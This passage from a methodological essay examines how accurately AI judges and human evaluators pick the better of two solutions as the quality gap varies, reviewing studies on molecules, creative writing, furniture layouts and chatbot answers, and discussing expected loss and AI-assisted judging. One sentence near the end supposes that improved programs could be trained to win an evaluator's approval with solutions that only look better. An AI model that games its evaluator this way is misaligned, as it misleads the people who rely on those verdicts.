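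Recalibration can't separate solutions that already have the same score. Where it spreads out compressed scores, it also spreads out their noise, so the ranking stays as unreliable as before. Recalibration is useful when the score itself matters, such as for a pass mark, but it doesn't help in choosing between two good solutions.

### Pairwise verdicts

Pairwise verdicts avoid the ceiling because the evaluator doesn't have to place either solution on a scale. An evaluator that would give both solutions full marks can still pick the better one. Seeing them together may also reveal a difference that it would miss when reading them separately. Pairwise comparison helps a lot at the top of the scale, where an evaluator whose scores correlate well with quality overall may still choose badly among several good candidates.

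When the two answers in Yagubyan's repeated comparisons were scored separately, their average scores differed by only 0.1 points. Yet in half of the tasks, at least 94% of a judge's pairwise verdicts favoured the same answer, although a stable preference for length or position, rather than a difference in quality, could produce such verdicts.

A single verdict doesn't show how much better the chosen solution is, and repeated verdicts can show this only over a limited range. The steep evaluator is right more than 99% of the time at gaps of both 20 and 30 points. In 100 verdicts, the better route could easily win every time at either gap, so the experimenter couldn't tell the gaps apart. This compresses large gaps, whereas a ceiling effect in pointwise scores hides gaps of any size among good solutions. Adding routes of intermediate quality fixes the compression, because a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry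 model can add up the smaller gaps between neighbours.

Pairwise judging also takes more judgments than scoring. Scoring 20 routes takes 20 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 190, or 380 in both orders. When the goal is to find the best route, an evaluator can use fewer judgments by scoring all 20 and then comparing only the top five with one another in both orders, which adds 20 judgments. If more than five routes share the top score, all of them should be compared, because the scores don't distinguish between them.

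## What measurements by quality gap have found

Researchers have reported evaluator accuracy at several gap sizes for molecules, creative writing, furniture layouts and chatbot answers. In each case, the evaluator was an AI model or a computer program. Most of these results come from papers with other aims, such as choosing drug candidates, so the pairs are often poorly suited to measuring a discrimination curve.

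### Molecules

Drug researchers can propose far more molecules than they can test in a laboratory. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* introduces PRISMS, a method that uses pairwise comparisons to decide which molecules to test next. A program that uses few resources judges every eligible pair. An evaluator that uses more resources then judges a small selection of those pairs.

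One experiment used Claude Opus 5.5 as the expensive evaluator. Its task was to identify which of two molecules had the higher value of one property: solubility, inhibition of a liver enzyme, or activity at a dopamine receptor. The true values came from past laboratory measurements, and the quality gap was the difference between the two values, divided by the standard deviation of that property's dataset. If the values are normally distributed, two random molecules differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average.

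Pooled across the three properties, Claude's accuracy rose from near chance at the smallest gaps to about 65% at the largest. It might keep rising at larger gaps, or it might have levelled off because Claude knows the relevant chemistry for only some pairs. If Claude knew the answer for 30% of pairs and guessed on the rest, it would be right 65% of the time however large the gap.

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs behind each point, so these possibilities are hard to tell apart. The pairs appear to come from test campaigns of 12 rounds, run three times for each property. At the method's default budget of 100 comparisons per round, that would be at most 10,800 pairs.

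The pairs are also not random. PRISMS gives the expensive evaluator the pairs whose order is most uncertain, which tend to be molecules with similar estimated values. If the true values of two such molecules turn out to be far apart, the earlier estimates were badly wrong, so these molecules may be unusually easy to misjudge. Claude might do better on random pairs with the same gap.

This selection also makes average accuracies misleading. In a separate evaluation, the cheap program's accuracy rose from about 60% in the first round to 68% by the ninth, above Claude's accuracy even at the largest quality gaps. But the cheap program judges both easy and hard pairs, so the two evaluators would have to be tested on the same pairs to show which is better.

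Most of the paper's experiments replaced Claude with a simulated expert that gave the right answer 75% of the time at every gap, like the flat evaluator described earlier. On a measure of how quickly PRISMS found the ten best molecules, it scored 0.162 with the simulated expert and 0.105 with Claude. The simulated expert was therefore an optimistic stand-in for Claude, although the difference may be due to its higher average accuracy as well as the shape of its accuracy curve.

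In another simulation, PRISMS performed best when the expert's errors were concentrated on close pairs, and worse when they were spread evenly or depended on the molecules' chemical structure. This fits Brocai and Becker's argument that pairs far apart in quality matter most for a ranking. An evaluator like Claude, whose errors fall mostly on close pairs, may therefore be more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

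### Creative writing

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B-Instruct, an AI judge also used in the paper to train language models, on pairs of creative writing pieces. Two experts had rated each of the 1,086 pieces from 1 to 5, and a third had reviewed the ratings and settled disagreements. The quality gap is the difference between the two pieces' ratings.

The table gives the reported accuracies. The intervals and the comparison noise are recalculated from them.

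| Gap (rating points) | Pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval | Comparison noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 55.1% | ±5.7 points | 7.8 |
| 2 | 209 | 63.5% | ±6.5 points | 5.8 |
| 3 | 125 | 64.4% | ±8.4 points | 8.1 |
| 4 | 53 | 56.2% | ±13.4 points | 25.6 |

The noise comes from solving Thurstone's formula for σ:

σ = Δ / Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. At a gap of 2, for example, Φ⁻¹(0.635) is 0.345, and 2 / 0.345 = 5.8. The results match the values that Zhao and colleagues report, apart from small rounding differences. Each noise figure is just the accuracy in another form, so the value of 25.6 isn't separate evidence that something unusual happens at a gap of 4.

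Accuracy fell by 8 percentage points between gaps of 3 and 4, but this may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 8. That interval treats each pair as one observation, although the judge gave three verdicts on each. If those verdicts were completely independent, the interval for accuracy at a gap of 4 would shrink to ±7.7 points, but the interval for the fall would still just include zero.

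If the simplest version of Thurstone's model is right, a single noise value should fit all four gaps. The best fit is 8.8 rating points, which predicts accuracies of 55%, 59%, 63% and 68%. If each pair is counted once, chance would produce a misfit at least as large as the observed one about one time in six. If all the verdicts were independent, the misfit would be too large to attribute to chance. The first calculation is probably closer to the truth, because AI judges usually repeat most of their verdicts, but 53 pairs are too few to determine whether the misfit is due to chance.

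The intervals are too wide to support Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the judge discriminates best at a gap of 2, where the noise is lowest. The data do show that the judge is weak. With a noise of 8.8, its 75% threshold would be 5.9 rating points, but the largest possible gap on the 1-to-5 scale is 4.

The ratings account for some of this weakness. Because they are whole numbers, two pieces rated 3 and 4 could be almost equally good or nearly two points apart. The experts agreed on 81.5% of their ratings, so some 1-point gaps are probably errors. At a gap of 4, every pair consists of a piece rated 1 and a piece rated 5. If few pieces had those ratings, many of the 53 pairs would share a piece and would not be independent.

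Zhao and colleagues describe 1,037 pairs with five verdicts each, but report results for only 675 pairs with three verdicts each. They don't explain what happened to the other 362 pairs. If the judge gave no clear verdict on those, the reported accuracies would leave out many of the hard cases.

They also used these data to compare pairwise verdicts with pointwise scores. On average, the judge's score rose by only 0.028 points for each additional point of expert rating. The formula from the previous section gives a comparison noise of √2 × 0.707 / 0.028, or about 36, which is 4.5 times the noise of the pairwise verdicts at a gap of 1. At a gap of 4, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.4.

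Even the 4.5 is very uncertain, because it comes from dividing by a slope close to zero. With 1,086 pieces and a squared correlation of 0.003, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.002 to 0.058. The scores may therefore contain no information about quality, or may be only about twice as noisy as the pairwise verdicts.

### Furniture layouts

In *CoHABIT*, Obzherin, Atlangirieva and colleagues (2026) evaluated furniture layouts in apartments. They moved an object in each of 50 layouts by 5, 10, 20 or 40 cm, which gave 50 pairs of original and altered layouts at each distance.

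The evaluator in this test was a program that checks layouts for rule violations, such as objects that overlap or block a door. It adds three penalty points for each critical fault and one for each minor fault, then picks the layout with the lower total. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

If the program always preferred the original layout when it found a new critical fault in the altered one, and otherwise declared a tie, its accuracy would be

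accuracy = *f* + (1 − *f*) / 2

where *f* is the share of altered layouts in which it found a new critical fault.

| Distance moved | New critical fault found | Accuracy from the formula | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 56% | 78% | 77% |
| 10 cm | 82% | 91% | 86% |
| 20 cm | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| 40 cm | 98% | 99% | 92% |

The formula almost exactly predicts the accuracy at 5 cm. The 77% score therefore probably comes mostly from correct verdicts and ties, with few wrong choices. An evaluator that could not declare ties would get the same score if it chose wrongly on 23% of pairs.

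At larger distances, the program found almost every new fault but still sometimes rated the altered layout above the original. Moving an object can create an overlap while removing other faults. In one example, the altered layout had new overlaps between a sofa and tables, but its total penalty fell from 38 to 37. A rule about gaps seems to cause some of these errors. On the paper's main set of 300 pairs, which includes other kinds of alteration, leaving out that rule raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points.

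Accuracy levels off at about 92%, which looks like a lapse rate of 8%. But this program would make the same errors every time, so repeating the test wouldn't reduce them, though changing the rules might.

The slight fall in accuracy between 20 and 40 cm equals the effect of changing one correct verdict to a tie. The 95% intervals are up to about ±12 points at 5 cm and ±7 or 8 at the largest distances. The real uncertainty may be greater, because the 50 layouts came from only 19 apartment plans.

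Distance is also a poor measure of the quality gap. Moving a chair 10 cm may block a passage in one room and make no difference in another. Obzherin and colleagues chose which objects to move, and in which directions, based on the overlap at 40 cm, so an object moved 5 cm may not yet touch anything. The altered layout may then be no worse than the original, and a tie would be a reasonable verdict. If two objects overlap, however, the layout is invalid, rather than valid but worse.

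The paper also tested an AI judge, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which looked at images of the floor plans. On the main set, it was right on 96% of the pairs with a moved object, compared with 88% for the program. When an object was rotated instead, the AI judge scored 78% and the program 95%. These results are grouped by type of alteration, so they don't show how the AI judge's accuracy changes with distance.

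### Chatbot answers

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers to users' questions. The answers came mostly from versions of Meta's Llama model. Each answer had a reference label between 0 and 1, and the quality gap was the difference between the two labels in a pair.

GPT-5 first scored each answer from 0 to 100, which produced ties in 59.8% of pairs. When given both answers together, it returned a tie in only 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels differed. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these, and its accuracy was 78.5%. It could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not show.

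The evaluator's accuracy rose steadily with the gap, from 66.3% at small gaps to 94.1% at large ones. Landesberg reports these figures alongside the result for the 3,662 pairs, so they may apply only to those pairs. Under Thurstone's model, if the comparison noise is constant and there are no lapses, the large gaps should be about 3.7 times the small ones, because Φ⁻¹(0.941) / Φ⁻¹(0.663) = 1.56 / 0.42. Comparing this ratio with the ratio of the actual gaps would be a simple test of the model.

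In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer came from a deliberately unhelpful model, and GPT-5 was almost always right on these. If the accuracies by gap include these pairs, they probably raise the figure for large gaps, and the 94.1% partly measures how well GPT-5 recognises an obviously bad answer.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Landesberg took them from an earlier data release without checking them against new human judgements.

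*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI judges, found a similar rise. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. Agreement between GPT-4 and the people rose from 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The gap was the difference between the two models' win rates, so it describes the models and not the individual answers.

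Part of this rise would occur even if GPT-4 could not tell which answer to a given question was better. Suppose that GPT-4 and the people each prefer the stronger model's answer on a share *w* of questions, but that their choices are otherwise unrelated. They agree when both prefer the stronger model or both prefer the weaker one:

agreement = *w*² + (1 − *w*)² = (1 + *d*²) / 2

where *d* = 2*w* − 1 is the difference in win rates. Agreement would be 50% between equal models, 62.5% at a difference of 0.5, and 90.5% at a difference of 0.9. The near-perfect agreement on very unequal models is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 judged individual answers well. The 70% for closely matched models is better evidence, because unrelated choices would give only about 50%.

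These figures also leave out ties, including pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the votes on answers to the first part of each question. Overall agreement was 85% without ties and 66% with ties counted as a third possible verdict. Judges probably declare more ties between closely matched models, so including ties might make the curve steeper.

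### Pairs in which both solutions are valid

Pairs of correct programs that run at different speeds would be ideal for testing how well an evaluator compares valid solutions, because tests can confirm that both programs work and a timer can measure the quality gap. A brief search found no published curve of evaluator accuracy against quality gap for such pairs, though one may exist.

Of the measurements above, the molecule study comes closest, because a less soluble molecule is still a valid candidate and the gap in solubility was measured in a laboratory. But the molecules don't have to meet any requirements before they are compared, so the study can't show whether an evaluator that is good at finding broken solutions is also good at choosing between working ones.

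Data for testing evaluators on programs may already exist. *PerfArena* (2026) compares the speed of programs written by different AI models, counting only the correct ones. On its LeetCode problems, the share of programs that passed the tests ranged from 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini to 99.7% for GPT-6 Astra, so most attempts would be usable. The study also found that a model's correctness is a poor predictor of how fast its programs are. An experimenter would therefore have to time each program rather than assume that the stronger model wrote the faster one.

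To make the curve, the experimenter could pair correct programs for the same problem in the same language and measure the gap as the logarithm of the ratio of their running times. The evaluator would read both programs without running them and say which was faster.

### The measurements side by side

The studies measure gaps in different units, so a higher accuracy in this table doesn't mean a better evaluator.

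| Study | Evaluator | Quality gap | Pairs | Accuracy from small to large gaps | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference in a measured property, in standard deviations | Not given | Near 50% to about 65% | The method selected uncertain pairs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Instruct | Difference in expert ratings, 1 to 4 points | 288, 209, 125 and 53 | 55.1%, 63.5%, 64.4%, 56.2% | Few pairs at the largest gap |
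| Obzherin and colleagues | Rule-checking program | Distance an object was moved, 5 to 40 cm | 50 at each distance | 77%, 86%, 93%, 92%, with ties as half right | Distance is a poor measure of quality |
| Landesberg | GPT-5 | Difference in reference labels from 0 to 1 | 7,000, or 3,662 with tied scores | 66.3% to 94.1% | Quality of the reference labels |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | Difference in the models' win rates | 15 pairs of models | 70% to nearly 100% agreement with people, without ties | The gap is between models, not answers |

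## What a curve says about relying on an evaluator

A discrimination curve lets the experimenter predict an evaluator's average accuracy on a task with a different mix of quality gaps, as long as the solutions are otherwise like those in the test.

### Expected accuracy and expected loss

Let *w*(Δ) be the share of pairs in the new task that have a gap of Δ. Then

expected accuracy = Σ *w*(Δ) × P(correct at Δ)

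This counts every error equally, although choosing a route that is 40 points worse does far more harm than choosing one that is 2 points worse. The expected loss is the average amount of quality that the evaluator's errors give up:

expected loss = Σ *w*(Δ) × Δ × (1 − P(correct at Δ))

The table shows the results of both formulas for the dispatcher and the AI model whose curves were fitted earlier, on an invented task where half of the pairs differ by only 2 points.

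| Gap (points) | Share of pairs | Dispatcher's accuracy | Dispatcher's loss | AI model's accuracy | AI model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 57% | 0.9 | 62% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 20% | 68% | 1.6 | 76% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10% | 81% | 1.9 | 86% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 10% | 94% | 1.2 | 88% | 2.4 |
| 40 | 10% | 96% | 1.6 | 88% | 4.8 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 69% | 1.2 | 72% | 1.5 |

The AI model is right more often than the dispatcher but loses more quality overall. Most of the difference comes from the pairs with a gap of 40, where each of the AI model's mistakes loses a lot of quality.

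The dispatcher errs on 32% of pairs at a gap of 5 points and on 4% at a gap of 40. Errors at the larger gap are eight times rarer, but each one loses eight times as many points, so the average loss is 1.6 points per pair at both gaps. If the dispatcher never lapsed, the loss would shrink towards zero at large gaps. With a 4% lapse rate, the loss starts rising again at a gap of about 24 points, because nearly all errors beyond that gap are lapses and the error rate no longer falls.

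The mix of quality gaps hardly affects the accuracy of the creative-writing judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, but it does affect the expected loss. With the mix in their test, the judge's average accuracy was 59.5% and its expected loss was 0.75 rating points. If all four gaps were equally common, accuracy would be 59.8% and the expected loss would rise to 1.00 points.

To find the mix of gaps for a new task, the experimenter measures the quality of a sample of its solutions, which doesn't require any verdicts. But errors in the quality measurements spread the gaps out, which makes the task look easier than it is. With the simulator described earlier, gaps with a true standard deviation of 10 points would appear to have a standard deviation of 12.2.

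The loss formula also treats every point of quality as equally valuable. If a route 40 points too long keeps the driver from finishing the shift, the experimenter should replace Δ with the actual loss from the error.

The same reasoning shows when to get a second opinion on an evaluator's choice. Landesberg writes the expected benefit of checking a choice as the probability that it is wrong times the quality gap when it is wrong. In his data, asking the evaluator for a confidence interval around each score and checking the cases with the widest intervals worked better than checking the cases where its top two scores were closest. When a quarter of the cases could be checked, using the widest intervals captured 26% of the improvement over random checking that perfect targeting would have achieved, compared with 5% for the closest scores. Checking the closest scores was about as good as checking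 at random, partly because the top scores were nearly always tied.

### Far pairs decide a ranking

How much an error matters also depends on how people use the verdicts. Brocai and Becker argue that when verdicts go into a ranking, most of the damage to the ranking comes from errors on pairs far apart in quality.

Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If the strengths of two texts differ by Δ, then

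ln P(stronger text wins) − ln P(weaker text wins) = Δ

Reversing a verdict therefore changes the log-likelihood of the data by Δ. At a strength difference of 0.1, the weaker text should win 47.5% of the time, so a win for it is almost no evidence of an evaluator error, but at a difference of 3 it should win less than 5% of the time, and a win is strong evidence of an error.

That shows how surprising an error is, which isn't quite the same as how much it harms the ranking. When every text meets every other text equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks texts by their number of wins, and reversing one verdict moves one win from one text to the other, whatever the gap between them. The harm therefore depends on how the errors add up. Errors on close pairs largely cancel, because a text loses some wins to slightly weaker texts and gains some from slightly stronger ones. Errors on far pairs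 don't cancel in this way for the best texts, which can only lose wins, or for the worst, which can only gain them. Brocai and Becker similarly say that far errors tend to push a text's score in one direction and compress the scale.

Their simulation of judges that agreed with simulated humans 60% of the time supports this. As more of a judge's disagreements fell on far pairs, its ranking became much worse, even though it did better on close pairs. The effect was smaller when judges guessed on close pairs instead of contradicting the humans. It also shrank as overall agreement rose, because all the judges then produced nearly correct rankings.

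Brocai and Becker also tested six small AI models on two collections of texts that people had rated. One was 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other was 200 student essays graded from 1 to 6. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and its consistency was the share of pairs on which it chose the same text both times. Brocai and Becker then correlated consistency with how well the model's ranking matched the human one, across the 12 combinations of model and collection.

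The last two columns are recalculated from the published results for each model.

| Pairs used to measure consistency | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Reading passages only | Essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Closest quarter | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Farthest quarter | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Consistency on far pairs predicts a good ranking in both collections. The weak correlation for close pairs comes entirely from the reading passages. With only six models per collection, the correlations for each collection are rough, and even the combined correlation for close pairs, 0.25, has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.7. The data therefore support using far pairs to choose a judge, but they don't show that close pairs are uninformative.

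An evaluator with low overall consistency can still rank texts about as well as a much more consistent one. On the reading passages, the smallest Gemma model chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings had correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the human ranking. Counting a verdict as a tie when it changed with the order cancelled most of Gemma's order bias, and its verdicts on far pairs were enough to produce a reasonable ranking.

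Both collections come from education, and all six models were small. Brocai and Becker chose small models because larger ones already scored close to the maximum.

### Choosing the best of several good solutions

Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve. Close pairs already matter most when the task is to pick one solution from several good ones. If routes have optimality gaps with a standard deviation of 5 points, two random routes differ by 5.6 points on average, while the best two of four differ by 3.7 and the best two of ten by 2.7.

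Landesberg studied this task with 5,000 user prompts and four AI-written answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was its pick, with ties broken at random. He measured the result by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the evaluator achieves:

recovery = (average quality of its picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random picks)

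A recovery of 0% means the evaluator does no better than choosing at random, and 100% means it always picks the best answer. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

The correlation was misleading because 81% of the variation in the reference labels was between prompts. GPT-5 often correctly scored all the answers to one prompt lower than all the answers to another. This raises the correlation but doesn't help choose among four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two thirds of the pairs had tied scores. A discrimination curve avoids this problem because both solutions in each pair answer the same prompt.

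For a choice between two solutions, recovery follows directly from the expected loss. Random choice loses half of the average gap, so

recovery = 1 − expected loss / (average gap / 2)

In the invented task above, the average gap is 9 points, so choosing at random would lose 4.5 points on average. The dispatcher's recovery is 73% and the AI model's is 67%.

Landesberg also showed that easy pairs can make an evaluator look better. When he added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, GPT-5's correlation with the labels rose from 0.47 to 0.82, its agreement with them on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. But GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four good answers. He therefore recommends testing evaluators on candidates as similar to each other as those they will have to choose between.

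The two papers are about different uses, which is why this seems to contradict Brocai and Becker's advice. A ranking of 200 essays contains many far pairs, and they largely determine whether the strong essays end up above the weak ones. A choice among four good answers may contain no far pairs, in which case an evaluator's skill on them is irrelevant. Both papers treat large errors as worse than small ones, since recovery barely falls when an evaluator picks an answer almost as good as the best. An evaluator that screens out weak solutions should be tested mainly on far pairs, and one that chooses among finalists mainly on close ones.

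A test of the final choice should also use the procedure that people will use in practice. With two answers, asking GPT-5 for a direct comparison instead of scores raised its recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four answers, comparing all six pairs did worse than scoring each answer. GPT-5's recovery was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores, and GPT-4.1-mini's was 12.3% and 26.2%. The four-answer tests used only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above the 21.0% in the main study that its 40 prompts were probably unusual. Still, the results are a reason to check that pairwise comparison helps before using it.

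### When the solutions improve but the evaluator doesn't

Suppose the route-planning programs improve while the dispatcher keeps comparing random pairs of their routes. Bad routes become rarer and the optimality gaps cluster near zero, so the dispatcher's average accuracy falls even though the curve stays the same. The table shows this effect for three values of the gaps' standard deviation, assuming for simplicity that the gaps are normally distributed.

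| Standard deviation of optimality gaps | Average gap between two routes | Dispatcher's accuracy | Expected loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11.3 | 78% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 5 points | 5.6 | 68% | 1.3 | 53% |
| 2 points | 2.3 | 58% | 0.8 | 25% |

The dispatcher's errors become more frequent but less harmful, because less is at stake in each choice. The dispatcher also becomes less useful. Their choices are on average 4.2 points better than random ones at first, but only 0.3 points better in the last row.

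The curve may change if the new solutions differ from those in the test. The dispatcher may have spotted bad routes by their crossing lines, which the new programs may never produce. Comparison noise would then be higher at the same quality gaps. Developers may also have trained the new programs to win the dispatcher's approval, which could produce routes that look better than they are.

To tell these causes apart, the experimenter needs a new sample of pairs with independently measured gaps:

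1. Use the old curve and the new gaps to predict the evaluator's accuracy.
2. Collect verdicts on the new pairs and compare the observed accuracy with the prediction, allowing for the uncertainty in both.
3. If they differ, plot accuracy at each gap to see where the new curve departs from the old one.
4. Have the evaluator judge some of the original pairs again, or similar ones if it may remember them.

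Suppose the dispatcher's accuracy was 78% in the original test, the old curve predicts 68% for the new gaps, and the observed accuracy is 59%. Smaller gaps then explain 10 percentage points of the fall, and a change in the curve explains the other 9. If the dispatcher does as well as before when retested on the original pairs, the new solutions are harder to judge at the same gap. If accuracy on the original pairs has also fallen, the dispatcher has changed, perhaps through tiredness or loss of practice. An AI evaluator may have changed because its provider updated the model.

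Without independent quality measurements, it is impossible to tell whether the quality gaps are smaller or the evaluators have become less sensitive. Either could cause more disagreement between evaluators, or more verdicts that reverse with the order of presentation.

The same distinction appears in theoretical work on scoring models trained on comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that such a model orders two answers correctly whenever its error in estimating their score difference is smaller than the true difference. Accuracy can therefore fall because the differences shrink or because the errors grow. The errors tend to be larger when the training comparisons don't cover the kinds of differences that occur in the new task.

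Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of model on four collections of human preferences and tested all four on the same general-purpose pairs. The version trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety, gave larger score differences than the one trained on SHP, but it was right on 74.0% of the test pairs, compared with 78.4% for the SHP version. They attribute the gap in accuracy to SHP's better coverage of the differences in the test. But another AI model labelled the test pairs, so the accuracies partly measure agreement with that model.

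### Comparing people with and without AI help

When solutions become harder to tell apart, human evaluators can use an AI assistant. Average accuracy could show whether the assistant helps, but comparing discrimination curves with and without it also shows which kinds of errors it prevents or causes.

For the delivery routes, the experimenter could randomly assign dispatchers to judge either alone or with the assistant, using the same pairs, time limit and instructions. Having each dispatcher do both would need fewer people, because differences between dispatchers would cancel out, but the first condition may affect the second. Separate groups avoid this. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 people and found that interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased.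 If dispatchers always worked alone first, practice would improve their results with the assistant.

The AI model should also judge the pairs on its own. If dispatchers always followed its advice, their curve would match the AI model's. In the fitted example, the threshold would fall but the lapse rate would triple. An experimenter who looked only at the threshold would report an improvement without noticing that the dispatchers had stopped contributing.

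The next table shows three other possible results, each with one parameter changed.

| Result with the assistant | Threshold | Accuracy at a gap of 5 | Accuracy at a gap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.4 points | 68% | 96% |
| Comparison noise falls from 10 points to 7 | 5.2 points | 74% | 96% |
| Lapse rate falls from 4% to 1% | 6.9 points | 69% | 99% |
| New 5-point bias towards the longer explanation | 8.4 points | 66% | 96% |

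Lower comparison noise means the assistant helps dispatchers see finer differences, perhaps by measuring sections of the route. A lower lapse rate means it catches slips, such as reading the wrong map, but doesn't help with close pairs. For the mix of gaps in the first table of this section, each improvement reduces the expected loss from 1.2 points to 1.0. The threshold falls in both cases, so the experimenter has to look at the noise and the lapse rate separately.

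The bias in the last row would be easy to miss because it lowers average accuracy at a gap of 5 by only 2 percentage points. But at that gap, accuracy is 81% when the better route has the longer explanation and 50% when it has the shorter one. The experimenter can detect this by fitting the signed curve with A as the route with the longer explanation. It also helps to compare the two groups separately on pairs where the AI model's advice was right and pairs where it was wrong. If dispatchers rely on the assistant too much, they will do worse with it than without it on the pairs where its advice was wrong.

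A short search found no published experiment that compares people with and without AI help on pairs of solutions across a range of measured quality gaps. The closest research is on two people making judgments together. *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026) describes a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people judged which of two displays contained a pattern with a different contrast. Each answered alone, and if they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. The researchers fitted curves for each person and for the pair.

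*Learning to Make Collective Decisions* uses the same kind of fit and divides the steepest slope of the pair's curve by that of its better member. A ratio above 1 means that working together beat relying on the better person alone. For an assisted dispatcher, the comparison should likewise be with whichever of the dispatcher and the AI model is better alone. If their errors were independent and the dispatcher combined both impressions perfectly, the joint noise would be

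σ = 1 / √(1/10² + 1/5²) = 4.5 points

This is less than half of the dispatcher's own noise, but only slightly below the AI model's 5 points.

Working together can change people's biases as well as their sensitivity. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, 22 pairs looked for changes in images. The pairs told changes from non-changes better than their better members did alone, but they were also more willing to report a change. A single accuracy figure would have mixed the two effects.

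Some experiments with AI partners have part of the required design. *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell* asked people to make visual judgements at three levels of difficulty, before and after seeing a human or machine partner's answer. People's second answers were more accurate than their first, but the analysis compared this improvement across partners and confidence levels, not across difficulty levels.

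Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a more practical task, checking facts in AI-written text. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but showing its verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. People judged single claims, so there was no quality gap between two solutions, but the same two kinds of assistance could be tested on pairs of routes. If the results carried over, dispatchers who saw the AI model's verdict would repeat more of its lapses on easy pairs than dispatchers who saw only its distance measurements.
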